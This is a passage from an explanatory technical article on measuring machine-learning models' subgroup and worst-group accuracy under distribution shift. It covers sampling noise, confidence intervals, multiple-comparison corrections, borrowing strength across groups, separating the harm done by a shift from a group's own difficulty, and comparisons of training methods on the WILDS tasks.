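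On some of the smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to almost zero as the number of groups grew, even though accuracy across all groups stayed relatively high. This was partly due to chance and partly because a larger set of groups is more likely to include one that really is difficult. Mussard and colleagues estimate the effect of chance with $\sqrt{2\ln G}$ in place of $c_G$, but this approximation is meant for very large numbers of groups. For the ten groups in the earlier example, it gives an expected score of 71.4 per cent, which is 2.4 points too low.

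Sampling error in the worst-group score affects training as well as reporting. Developers often try many settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. If that score is mostly noise, or zero for nearly every setting, it is of little use for choosing between them.

Mussard and colleagues propose choosing settings by top-M worst-group accuracy instead, which is the average of the $M$ lowest subgroup accuracies:

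$$W_M = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_{(i)}, \qquad a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots$$

They tested it with $M = 3$ on a method that trains on equal numbers of examples from each group. With 64 groups, the table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data for settings chosen by each of three scores.

| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by lowest three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
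| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the lowest three groups gave a better result than choosing by the worst group in five of the six datasets, but only the gains for birds and plants were large compared with their margins of error. In four datasets, even overall accuracy was a better guide to worst-group accuracy than worst-group accuracy itself. With 16 groups, the lowest three groups were the better guide in only three of the six datasets.

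Mussard and colleagues still report worst-group accuracy as the final result, to allow comparison with earlier work. Using the top-M average as the final score would reduce the bias but not remove it. If ten groups each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and 100 examples, the lowest three scores average about 76 per cent. The top-M average would also make a failure in a single group look milder. If one group is at 40 per cent and the others are at 80, the lowest three average about 67 per cent.

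A low percentile is another alternative to the minimum. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent on each of 50 groups, and each group has 100 examples, the fifth-lowest score averages about 75 per cent, compared with 71 for the lowest. But the model could get every example in the four lowest groups wrong without changing the fifth-lowest score. With only ten groups, the lowest tenth is a single group, so a percentile offers little protection from noise.

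### Intervals for each group

Developers can report a confidence interval with every subgroup score. The simplest 95 per cent interval is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable for small groups. If a model is right about all ten members of a group, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for testing medical imaging models by subgroup, use the Wilson interval for accuracy instead:

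$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat a$ is the measured accuracy and $z$ is 1.96. For ten correct predictions out of ten, it runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, can still understate it in small groups. If a model gets all ten examples in a group right, every resample of that group is also all correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that bootstrap intervals were close to the simple ones even in small groups, and recommends Bayesian intervals when any count involved is below ten.

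Intervals that properly account for sampling error are often too wide to support a conclusion. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, calculated the sample size needed for its comparison in 156 subgroups, and only 57 were large enough.

Separate intervals also do not correct the bias of the minimum. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) addresses the opposite bias when searching for the region of the data where members of a demographic group are most concentrated. Chance inflates the highest rate, so the paper suggests calculating a cautious lower bound for each region and taking the highest of those. For accuracy, developers could calculate an upper bound for each group and report the lowest. In the ten-group example, this would typically give about 81 per cent instead of 74, so it would not falsely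 indicate a failure. However, a small group would need a very low score to be flagged.

### Minimum sizes and merged groups

Many evaluations leave out the smallest groups. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, with each camera location as a group. They called the worst-location score "extremely brittle" because some locations had only a handful of photographs, so a single error could determine it. They instead reported the average accuracy over the 35 locations with at least 50 photographs.

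Even with 50 images, the standard error for one location would be 7 points at 50 per cent accuracy, and more if the camera took several pictures of the same animal. Averaging over 35 locations reduces this error considerably, but the average does not show the model's accuracy at its worst location.

Excluding small groups also removes the groups we know least about. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes this problem in American school tests, where reporting rules keep the scores of small ethnic groups out of official national and state results. This makes it harder to identify disparities, follow progress and direct resources. In a test over time, a fixed minimum size can also change which groups are counted. A location with 55 photographs one year and 45 the next would drop out, and worst-group accuracy might rise only because that location was missing.

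Merging small groups keeps their members in the test but can hide differences between them. If a model is 60 per cent accurate for one group of 100 and 80 per cent accurate for another of the same size, the merged score is 70 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points. The merged score is more precise than either group's own score, but it differs from each by 10 points.

### Pooling periods

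Developers can also get more examples by combining the latest period with earlier ones. This works well if accuracy has been steady, but they usually test the final step to find out whether it has.

Suppose a group has 100 test examples per quarter, and the model's accuracy on this group is 80 per cent in the first three quarters and 60 per cent in the fourth. Its accuracy for the whole year is 75 per cent, so the 20-point fall looks like a 5-point one. If developers know from earlier years that accuracy used to be 80 per cent, the fall is about four standard errors in the fourth quarter's data but only about 2.3 in the pooled data. Pooling therefore makes the change harder to detect, even though it uses four times as many examples.

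Pooling $k$ equal periods divides a drop in accuracy in the last period by $k$ but divides the standard error by only $\sqrt{k}$, so the drop becomes $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller relative to the noise. If the drop happened before the first pooled period, it keeps its full size and pooling helps, but developers seldom know when a change happened until they have detected it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

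Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If developers check ten groups for a change, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. Looking at ten scores and then testing only the lowest does not avoid this problem, because the choice already depended on all ten.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so with ten groups the threshold for each is 0.5 per cent. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which is less strict but gives the same protection. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest, compares the strongest with 5/10 per cent, the next with 5/9 per cent, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold.

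Comparing each group with a single opposite also reduces the number of tests. Ten groups need only ten tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. For women under 25, the opposite is everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25. This comparison leaves out men under 25 and women 25 or older, so it can't show whether age or sex accounts for the difference.

A stricter threshold misses more real failures. With ten groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. DriftInspector, which searches almost 200,000 subgroups of census records, requires a difference of 5 standard errors.

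### Borrowing strength from other groups

A group's own score is unbiased but noisy when the group is small. The overall score is far more stable, but it is the wrong answer for any group that differs from the average. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, describe a method that combines the two. In its simplest form, this kind of estimate is a weighted average of the group's measured accuracy $\hat a_g$ and the overall accuracy $A$:

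$$\tilde a_g = w_g\,\hat a_g + (1-w_g)\,A, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_g^2},$$

where $s_g$ is the group's standard error and $\tau$ is the typical difference between groups' true accuracies. If overall accuracy is 80 per cent, $\tau$ is 5 points and a group scores 68 per cent with a standard error of 4 points, the estimate is 72.7 per cent. With ten times as many examples, it would be 68.7.

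For groups defined by several attributes, SureMap also uses results from groups that share some of those attributes. The estimate for young women, for example, draws on results for other women and other young people, with weights estimated from the data. An organisation that bought its model can add summary results from other buyers. With those results, SureMap was more accurate than either the groups' own scores or the overall score in all the settings that Khodak and colleagues tried. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates from a related method for groups with fewer than 25 examples.

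*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* presents a more recent method, designed for students' test scores. The method estimates separately how much each coefficient in its model varies between areas. It then borrows more information from other areas for coefficients that are similar everywhere and less for those that differ. Earlier work used the same approach to borrow from previous rounds of a test, which suggests that data from earlier periods could help estimate a model's accuracy at the final step.

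All these methods assume that groups or periods resemble each other, so they are least accurate for a group that has just begun to fail. Suppose accuracy for one group falls to 60 per cent while overall accuracy stays at 80, and the latest period contains only 25 examples from that group. With $\tau$ again at 5 points, the estimate for the group would be about 76 per cent. Methods that adjust the amount of borrowing can reduce this error, but they need evidence that the group has changed, and 25 examples provide little.

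### How many examples a 5-point fall requires

Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, and developers have $n$ examples from before the fall and $n$ from after it. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}.$$

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To reach that in 80 per cent of samples, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84, or 2.80 standard errors in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

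$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.80\times 0.20 + 0.75\times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

The developers need about 1,090 labelled examples from that group in each period. If the group makes up 2 per cent of the data and they label examples at random, they need about 54,500 labelled examples per period. If they test ten groups with a Bonferroni correction, they need about 1,850 per group in each period. If they know the earlier accuracy almost exactly, they need only about 590 examples from the latest period.

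Detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to 55 per cent among the hospital's patients over 75 would take about 1,530 patients on each side of the comparison, or more than 15 years of discharges per side at 100 a year. With one year of discharges on each side, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more.

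## Separating harm done by the shift from a group's own difficulty

Even a precisely measured subgroup score does not show why a model does badly. Suppose the hospital had enough patients over 75 to be sure its classifier was right about only 60 per cent of them in 2023. Changes since the training years may have made the classifier outdated for these patients. Their returns to hospital may always have been hard to predict, or the 2023 records may contain more mistakes than the older ones. Retraining on recent data would help if the classifier is outdated, but probably not otherwise.

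The easiest check is to compare the group's accuracy with its accuracy in the training years. If the classifier was also correct for 60 per cent of the group's patients then, the shift is unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. If accuracy has fallen, the hospital still has to find out whether the newer patients would be harder for any model to classify.

### Holding the test data fixed

Developers usually measure the harm from a shift as the drop from in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on later data. Koh and colleagues point out that this compares scores on two different test sets, one of which may be harder. Their example is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow close together, so accuracy would be lower on densely planted fields even for a model trained on such fields.

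To separate harm done by the shift from a group's own difficulty, Koh and colleagues keep the test examples the same and change the training data. Ideally, developers would compare the original model with one trained on an equally large set of later data. There is rarely enough later data for this, so Koh and colleagues train the second model on a mixture of older and later data. They call this a mixed-to-test comparison.

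Their two satellite networks can be compared this way. The table adds worst-region scores and results on older images to the overall scores given earlier.

| Training images | Older images, overall | Older images, worst region | Later images, overall | Later images, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from before 2013 | 59.7% | 58.3% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Half from before 2013, half later | 59.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% | 48.6% |

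On later images, worst-region accuracy rose by 16.3 points, while overall accuracy rose by 4.4. Accuracy in Africa, the original network's worst region, must have risen by at least 16.3 points, because no region can score below the worst one. Both networks were tested on the same later images, so the difficulty of those images can't explain the improvement. A large part of the 37-point fall in Africa's accuracy therefore came from a mismatch between the training data and the later images.

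The second network still did 8.3 points worse in its worst region on later images than on older ones, and the comparison doesn't explain this remaining drop. The later images may be harder, or the network may have needed more of them in training. Koh and colleagues note that a mixed training set can understate the achievable accuracy, since one network has to fit both periods.

Comparing the two networks also doesn't show whether the second improved because its training images were newer or because more of them were African. Africa's share of the images was larger in the later years, so both probably changed. A third network, trained on newer images but with the original number of images from each region, would help separate the two effects.

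Holding the test data fixed can also reveal more harm than the usual comparison. In another *WILDS* task, models identify genetic treatments from microscope images of cells, and the shift is between batches of experiments. A network scored 35.9 per cent on held-out images from its training batches and 29.9 per cent on new batches, an apparent loss of 6.0 points. A network trained partly on the new batches scored 39.8 per cent on them, making the loss 9.9 points. The usual comparison understated the harm mainly because the new batches had a slightly easier mix of cell types.

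The method is hardest to apply to small groups. In toxic-comment detection, Koh and colleagues could not train a separate model on comments that mention Black people, which make up less than 4 per cent of the training data. Models trained to do equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments correctly classified 92.6 per cent of non-toxic comments that mention Christians, but only 72.2 per cent of those that mention Black people. Part of this gap could come from noisier labels, if annotators disagree more often about some identities, but how much is unknown.

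### Comparing an old model with a retrained one

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, apply the same idea to a whole series of periods. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy of a model trained at time $t$ and tested at time $\tau$. They divide it by the accuracy of a model retrained for the test period:

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}.$$

If the old model beats the retrained one, the ratio is set to 1. A ratio near 1 means retraining would gain little, so any fall in accuracy comes mostly from harder data. A low ratio means the old model is much less accurate than the retrained one.

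The temporal adaptation score makes this comparison over several future periods, using average accuracies. The stability horizon is the number of periods for which a model keeps at least a chosen share of the retrained model's accuracy.

In the yearbook photographs, for example, one model's accuracy around 1970 was about 99 per cent on photographs from its training period and 77 per cent on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90 per cent, so retrained models must have averaged roughly 77 / 0.9, or 86 per cent. By this measure, about 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder photographs and about 9 from the model's failure to adapt to the shift.

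Iovine and colleagues compared six training methods on the satellite images. Fine-tuning, which keeps training the same network as each year's images arrive, had an adaptation score of 75.9 per cent. Its stability horizon, the time it kept at least 60 per cent of the retrained accuracy, averaged 5.1 years. The method with the highest accuracy on images from its own training year, 32.8 per cent, had an adaptation score of 63.4 per cent and a stability horizon of 2.9 years.

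That 32.8 per cent is far below the 57.4 per cent that Koh and colleagues' mixed network reached on later images, so the retrained models are a poor guide to how difficult the images are. If a retrained model has too little training data, an old model can get a high ratio even though both do badly.

A third measure, the drift horizon, is the number of periods before changes in accuracy add up to more than a set threshold. It compares a model's accuracy with its own starting accuracy instead of with a retrained model's, so it can't separate slow adaptation from harder data. It also counts improvements as drift.

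Iovine and colleagues calculated these scores only over all examples, but developers could calculate the ratio for each group. With the mixed network as the reference, the original satellite network kept 92 per cent of the achievable accuracy overall (53.0 / 57.4) but only 66 per cent in the worst region (32.3 / 48.6).

### Changed inputs or a changed relation

A retrained model shows how much accuracy is recoverable, but not what went wrong. SHIFT, the method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, looks for the cause within subgroups. Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the model's error rates for people with inputs $x$ at the earlier and later dates. For a group $g$, the change in the error rate is

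$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_2[e_1(x)\mid g]-\mathbb{E}_1[e_1(x)\mid g]}_{\text{covariate part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_2[e_2(x)-e_1(x)\mid g]}_{\text{outcome part}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ average over the group's inputs at the two dates. The covariate part is the change that would have occurred if only the group's mix of inputs had changed. The outcome part is the change in error rates for people with the same inputs.

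For example, the hospital might have these results for patients over 75:

| Type of admission | Earlier share | Earlier error rate | Later share | Later error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 50% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Emergency | 50% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| All over 75 | | 40% | | 52.5% |

With the old error rates and the new mix, the group's error rate would be 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50 = 45 per cent. The covariate part is therefore 5 points, and the outcome part is the remaining 7.5.

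A large outcome part does not guarantee that retraining will help. Suppose 10 per cent of one kind of patient used to return, and the classifier predicts "does not return" for all of them. If 90 per cent now return, a retrained classifier can learn to predict "returns" and be right about 90 per cent of them. If 50 per cent now return, the outcome part is also large, but no model with the same inputs can be right about more than half of them.

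Before running SHIFT, developers choose a minimum subgroup size, as a share of the data, and a tolerance, the largest decline in performance they would accept. The first stage tests whether changed inputs have caused a decline larger than the tolerance in any subgroup above the minimum size. It also runs this test for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the most affected subgroup and the rest to test it.

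If either test detects a decline, the second stage tests whether individual variables or small sets of them could explain it. SHIFT flags a variable when the data can't rule out that a change in it accounts for the decline. A flagged variable is therefore a possible explanation to investigate, and a small dataset may produce several false flags.

In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for only 7.8 per cent of examples, and overall accuracy fell by about half a point. SHIFT detected the problem in 56 per cent of runs, while two general tests for changes in data detected it in 26 and 6 per cent. Many changes in data are harmless, so a test also needs to measure errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, also distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones and describes shifts in census and diabetes records as benign.

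### Two repairs guided by SHIFT

The real-data experiments in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* involve shifts between places instead of over time, but the calculations are the same. One model was trained on 3,166 census records from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower on 12,000 records from Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup of about half the Louisiana records in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points because of a changed relation, and it identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

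The researchers then used 2,000 more Louisiana records to compare two repairs. The first was to retrain the model for everyone using all the variables, and the second was to update it only for the affected subgroup using only the demographic variables. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Everyone | Subgroup found by SHIFT | Subgroup harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
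| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Updated for the subgroup only | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

Both repairs helped the subgroup that SHIFT had found, but full retraining did badly for another subgroup. The researchers chose that subgroup by searching for people whom full retraining had harmed, which favours the targeted update. The targeted update's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the two repairs' confidence intervals overlap in every column.

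The other experiment led to a fix that needed no retraining. A model trained at an academic hospital predicted which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy was 6.1 points lower at a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. In one subgroup, which made up about 42 per cent of the patients there, accuracy fell by 15.4 points.

SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals' data for this variable had been extracted differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant. A single hospital could easily have the same problem over time, for example after replacing its records system.

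### When the best possible predictor is still unequal

Some groups are harder to predict at every date. Even with unlimited, representative data and the best possible predictor, accuracy will generally differ between groups whose data differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that unequal scores are an unreliable sign of unfair treatment.

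Suppose a hospital knows only whether each patient has a certain warning sign. The sign means the same thing in groups A and B but is more common in B.

| Patients | Chance of returning | Best prediction | Accuracy | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sign | 10% | Does not return | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| With the sign | 70% | Returns | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent for group A and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78 per cent for group B. Patients with the same record get the same prediction, and no other prediction from that record would be right more often. The hospital could equalise the two accuracies only by making worse predictions for group A.

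Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled evaluation to the ordinary subgroup scores. The hospital would weight all its patients so that the warning sign is as common as in group B, then compare the weighted accuracy with group B's accuracy. Here both are 78 per cent, so the difference in inputs explains the gap. This resembles SHIFT's calculation of the covariate part, but compares groups instead of dates.

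The comparison can understate a problem because the weighted population includes group B. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the model's accuracy on group B's patients with the sign is 60 per cent instead of 70. Group B's accuracy is then 72 per cent. The weighted accuracy across all patients is 73.5 per cent, only 1.5 points higher, because most patients with the sign belong to group B. Weighting group A alone gives 78 per cent, which is 6 points higher than group B's accuracy.

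Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for inputs works in this example because patients with the same inputs are equally likely to return in both groups. If that likelihood differs between groups, the hospital can control for predicted risk instead, which means checking whether the model is equally well calibrated for each group. A difference in calibration suggests that the model fits one group badly.

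Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For predicting income, differences in inputs explained much of the gap in performance between groups, and adding each person's group as an input helped only a little. For predicting public health insurance, differences in inputs generally did not explain the gap, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, which means the other inputs lacked useful information about them.

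A bad model can pass the controlled evaluation. In the warning-sign example, a model that predicts "does not return" for everyone would be correct for 78 per cent of group A and 54 per cent of group B. Controlling for the sign would explain the whole 24-point gap, because the model is equally accurate in both groups for patients with the same record. Yet the best predictor would cut the gap to 8 points. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Developers should also check whether a better model would narrow the gap.

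### Missing inputs and the burden of errors

An obvious reply is that errors affect people whatever their cause. A patient sent home without the right support is no better off if the mistake was hard to avoid. In the example, 220 of every 1,000 patients in group B get a wrong prediction, compared with 140 in group A.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, treat gaps in error as discriminatory whatever their source, and use the source to choose a remedy. They split each group's error into three parts:

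- **Noise** is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor with the available inputs. Reducing it requires more informative inputs.
- **Bias** is error from a type of model that can't represent the group's pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model can reduce it.
- **Variance** is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. More examples from the group can reduce it.

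Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove in "Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" that if noise differs between groups, no model can have the same expected error for each group without extra information or added bias or variance. This agrees with Pfohl and colleagues, but also shows that the best possible performance for a group depends on which variables the data collectors chose to record.

For example, the hospital might start recording whether patients have help at home. Suppose this shows that two thirds of the patients with the warning sign have a 95 per cent chance of returning and the other third have a 20 per cent chance. The best predictor would be correct for 95 per cent of the larger part and 80 per cent of the smaller, or 90 per cent of all patients with the sign. If the split is the same in both groups, accuracy rises to 90 per cent for each and the gap disappears.

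To find out whether more examples would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on increasing amounts of data and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If a group's error is 30 per cent with 500 examples, 25 per cent with 1,000 and 22.5 per cent with 2,000, the curve levels off at 20 per cent. Further examples could then remove at most 2.5 points. In practice $\delta$ is hard to estimate, because most datasets are too small to show where the curve levels off.

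In their argument, Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves the people concerned, but they note that even accurate models can make disparities worse. Finding that a group is hard to predict helps developers choose a repair but doesn't settle whether they should use the model.

### Mistakes in the newest labels

A model's score can also fall because the test labels have become less reliable. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and is truly right with probability $a$, while a share $q$ of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, measured accuracy is

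$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 82 per cent. To check whether label errors explain a fall in a group's accuracy, developers can ask experts to relabel a random sample of the group's examples from both dates, without showing them the original labels or the model's predictions. If the experts disagree with many more of the newer labels than the older ones, label errors may account for part of the measured fall.

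Systematic mistakes are harder to notice. If patients in one group often return to a different hospital, the first hospital may record that they did not return. A model that learns this pattern will appear accurate. Reweighting the same records would not reveal the problem, so the hospital would need another source of data, such as insurance claims.

Retraining on faulty labels can then harm the group further. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested this by relabelling a quarter of one group's positive training cases as negative. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data fell more for the group with the false labels when the groups were easy to tell apart in the images. It did not fall significantly when they were hard to tell apart, because the model could learn the right pattern from the other group.

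### Choosing a repair

Different findings call for different repairs:

| Finding about the group | Repair |
|---|---|
| A model trained on recent data does much better on the same recent examples | Retrain the model, or update it for this group only |
| The way an input is recorded has changed | Correct the input and test again |
| Error is still falling as the group's training examples increase | Collect more examples from the group |
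| Outcomes vary widely among people with the same record | Record more informative inputs |
| Experts reject many of the newest labels | Correct the labels before retraining |

Several of these can apply at once. In Africa, for example, the original satellite network probably needed both newer images and more of them. After any repair, developers should score every group again, because the insurance experiment suggests that a repair for one group can harm another.

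People may depend on the model while it is being repaired. When data enter a distinctly different period, Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest switching to a model built for such periods, recalibrating the existing one, or requiring new validation before unrestricted use. The hospital could keep using its classifier for younger patients while nurses assess the over-75s themselves.

Withdrawing the model is the remaining option if no repair brings the group's errors down to an acceptable level, or if the labels are too unreliable to show whether one has. This applies even if the shift did no harm and the group was always hard to predict. Withdrawal helps only if the alternative is better, however. If a classifier correctly predicts the outcome for 60 per cent of patients over 75 and nurses do so for 55 per cent, replacing the classifier with the nurses' predictions would add 5 errors for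 every 100 of these patients.

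## Whether the two metrics favour different models

Developers who try to repair a model usually end up with several candidates, such as the original, a retrained version and one trained with group DRO. Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy lead to different choices only if they rank these candidates differently. They clearly do in some tasks, but in most of the few comparisons on later data, the same model scores highest on both.

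### A conflict with no change over time

The two metrics conflict most clearly on CivilComments-WILDS, the toxic-comment task whose 16 groups each combine an identity with a label. This case is static because most of the comments date from within a single year. Koh and colleagues trained a language model in several ways and averaged five runs of each.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
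|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighted by label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, grouped by label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, grouped by label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Standard training has the highest overall accuracy of the four methods but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Toxic comments are rare, so standard training can reach a low average error while missing many of them. Reweighting makes toxic and non-toxic comments count equally in training. The reweighted model makes about 3,200 more mistakes than the standard one on the 133,782 test comments, but its accuracy on its worst group is 13 points higher, a difference well outside the variation between runs.

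Dividing the comments into more detailed groups added little. When Koh and colleagues also separated comments that mention Black people, accuracy rose slightly on those comments but fell on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using all 512 combinations of label and identities gave similar results.

### The same winner on later satellite images

On the satellite task, which includes a real change over time, the two metrics mostly favour the same models. Koh and colleagues tried standard training, group DRO, IRM and CORAL. CORAL penalises a network if its internal features are distributed differently from one year to the next.

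| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 30.8% |
| IRM | 50.8% | 30.0% |
| CORAL | 50.5% | 31.7% |

Standard training had the highest accuracy both overall and in the worst region. CORAL came last overall but second in the worst region, where the differences are too small to rank it reliably against standard training or group DRO. Given the variation across three runs, its 0.9-point lead over group DRO there is only about one standard error, and its 0.6-point deficit to standard training is smaller still. Standard training's 2.5-point lead over CORAL in overall accuracy is clearer, at more than six standard errors.

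The comparison also favours standard training in two ways. Koh and colleagues chose most settings, such as the learning rate, for standard training and reused them for the other methods. They tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties separately and selected the weakest value available.

The other methods also treated years as groups, so none of them were designed to protect accuracy in a particular region. Grouping by region might not have helped Africa either. Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy in the training years, so group DRO would probably have given more weight to Europe or Asia.

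### Newer satellite results

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with a different network and five runs per method. They tested six existing methods and their own, LADDER. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each year, compares the visual style of the unlabelled later images with that of each training year, and gives more weight to classifiers from similar years. The table includes standard training, the two existing methods with the highest overall accuracy, and LADDER.

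| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 30.7% |
| RDM | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 29.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 31.5% |

Among the six existing methods, standard training had the highest accuracy in the worst region but tied for fourth in overall accuracy. ARM-CML, which adjusts its predictions to a summary of the unlabelled later images, had the highest overall accuracy. The two metrics therefore favour different methods, but only weakly, because ARM-CML trails standard training in the worst region by only about one standard error.

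LADDER led on both metrics, but its gains were uneven. Compared with standard training, it raised overall accuracy by 3.5 points and worst-region accuracy by 0.8 points, though the latter gain is within the noise. Average accuracy across regions rose by 3.6 points, so if the same region was worst for both methods, the others must have gained more than 4 points on average.

All these overall scores are below the original benchmark's 53.0 per cent, so they are useful mainly for comparing the methods with each other. The best available model, Crasto and Rolf's large pretrained network, beat the original benchmark by about 15 points on both metrics, far more than the differences between training methods in either table.

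Jiang and colleagues found a clearer conflict on a second task, identifying animals at new camera locations, where the shift is between places instead of over time. They reported overall accuracy and macro F1, which gives every species equal weight and is higher when a model finds most photographs of a species with few false identifications. LADDER had higher overall accuracy than ARM-CML (61.7 per cent compared with 54.1) but lower macro F1 (11.6 compared with 14.7). Common species and empty photographs dominate overall accuracy, so a model can lead on it while doing worse on rare animals.

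### Predicting both scores from earlier accuracy

The same satellite model often leads on both metrics, perhaps because both closely track accuracy on images from the training years. *Accuracy on the Line* compares 162 models, ranging from random forests and nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. It plots their accuracy on held-out images from the training years against their overall and worst-region accuracy on images from 2016 onwards. On a probit scale, which stretches distances near 0 and 100 per cent, the models lie close to a straight line for both metrics.

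The fit has an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in both cases, so earlier accuracy accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation between models. If both later scores rise with the same earlier score, models will usually rank in the same order on both.

The paper gives a simple mathematical model in which this happens. Each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Over time, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by a factor $\gamma$, and the clouds also move in a random direction that has nothing to do with the models being tested. When the data have many dimensions, a linear classifier's accuracies before and after the change satisfy

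$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{later}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{earlier}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.8, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy falls to about 85, and one with 80 per cent falls to about 75. Both lose accuracy, but the order stays the same. If every region followed a rising line of this kind, a model with higher earlier accuracy would be better in every region later, and the two metrics could not disagree.

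Earlier accuracy can closely predict later accuracy across very different models without reliably ranking similar ones. With an $R^2$ of 0.98, the typical distance from the line is about 14 per cent of the standard deviation across models ($\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$). If the models' later accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical model would be about 1.4 points off the line, ignoring the probit scale. The four training methods that Koh and colleagues compared differ by at most 2.3 points on the worst region, so a line this accurate would not reliably rank them.

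The fit is also looser for the worst region when only a model's settings, training time or amount of training data vary. $R^2$ is then above 0.91, compared with above 0.99 for overall accuracy. Developers usually choose between models that differ only in these ways.

Under some shifts, plotting models' accuracy on the original data against their accuracy on the new data gives no useful line. In tumour detection, models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue from the original hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 per cent on tissue from a new one. Pretraining can also move a model off the line, as it did with CLIP in Li and colleagues' comparison.

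### When higher overall accuracy comes with lower minority accuracy

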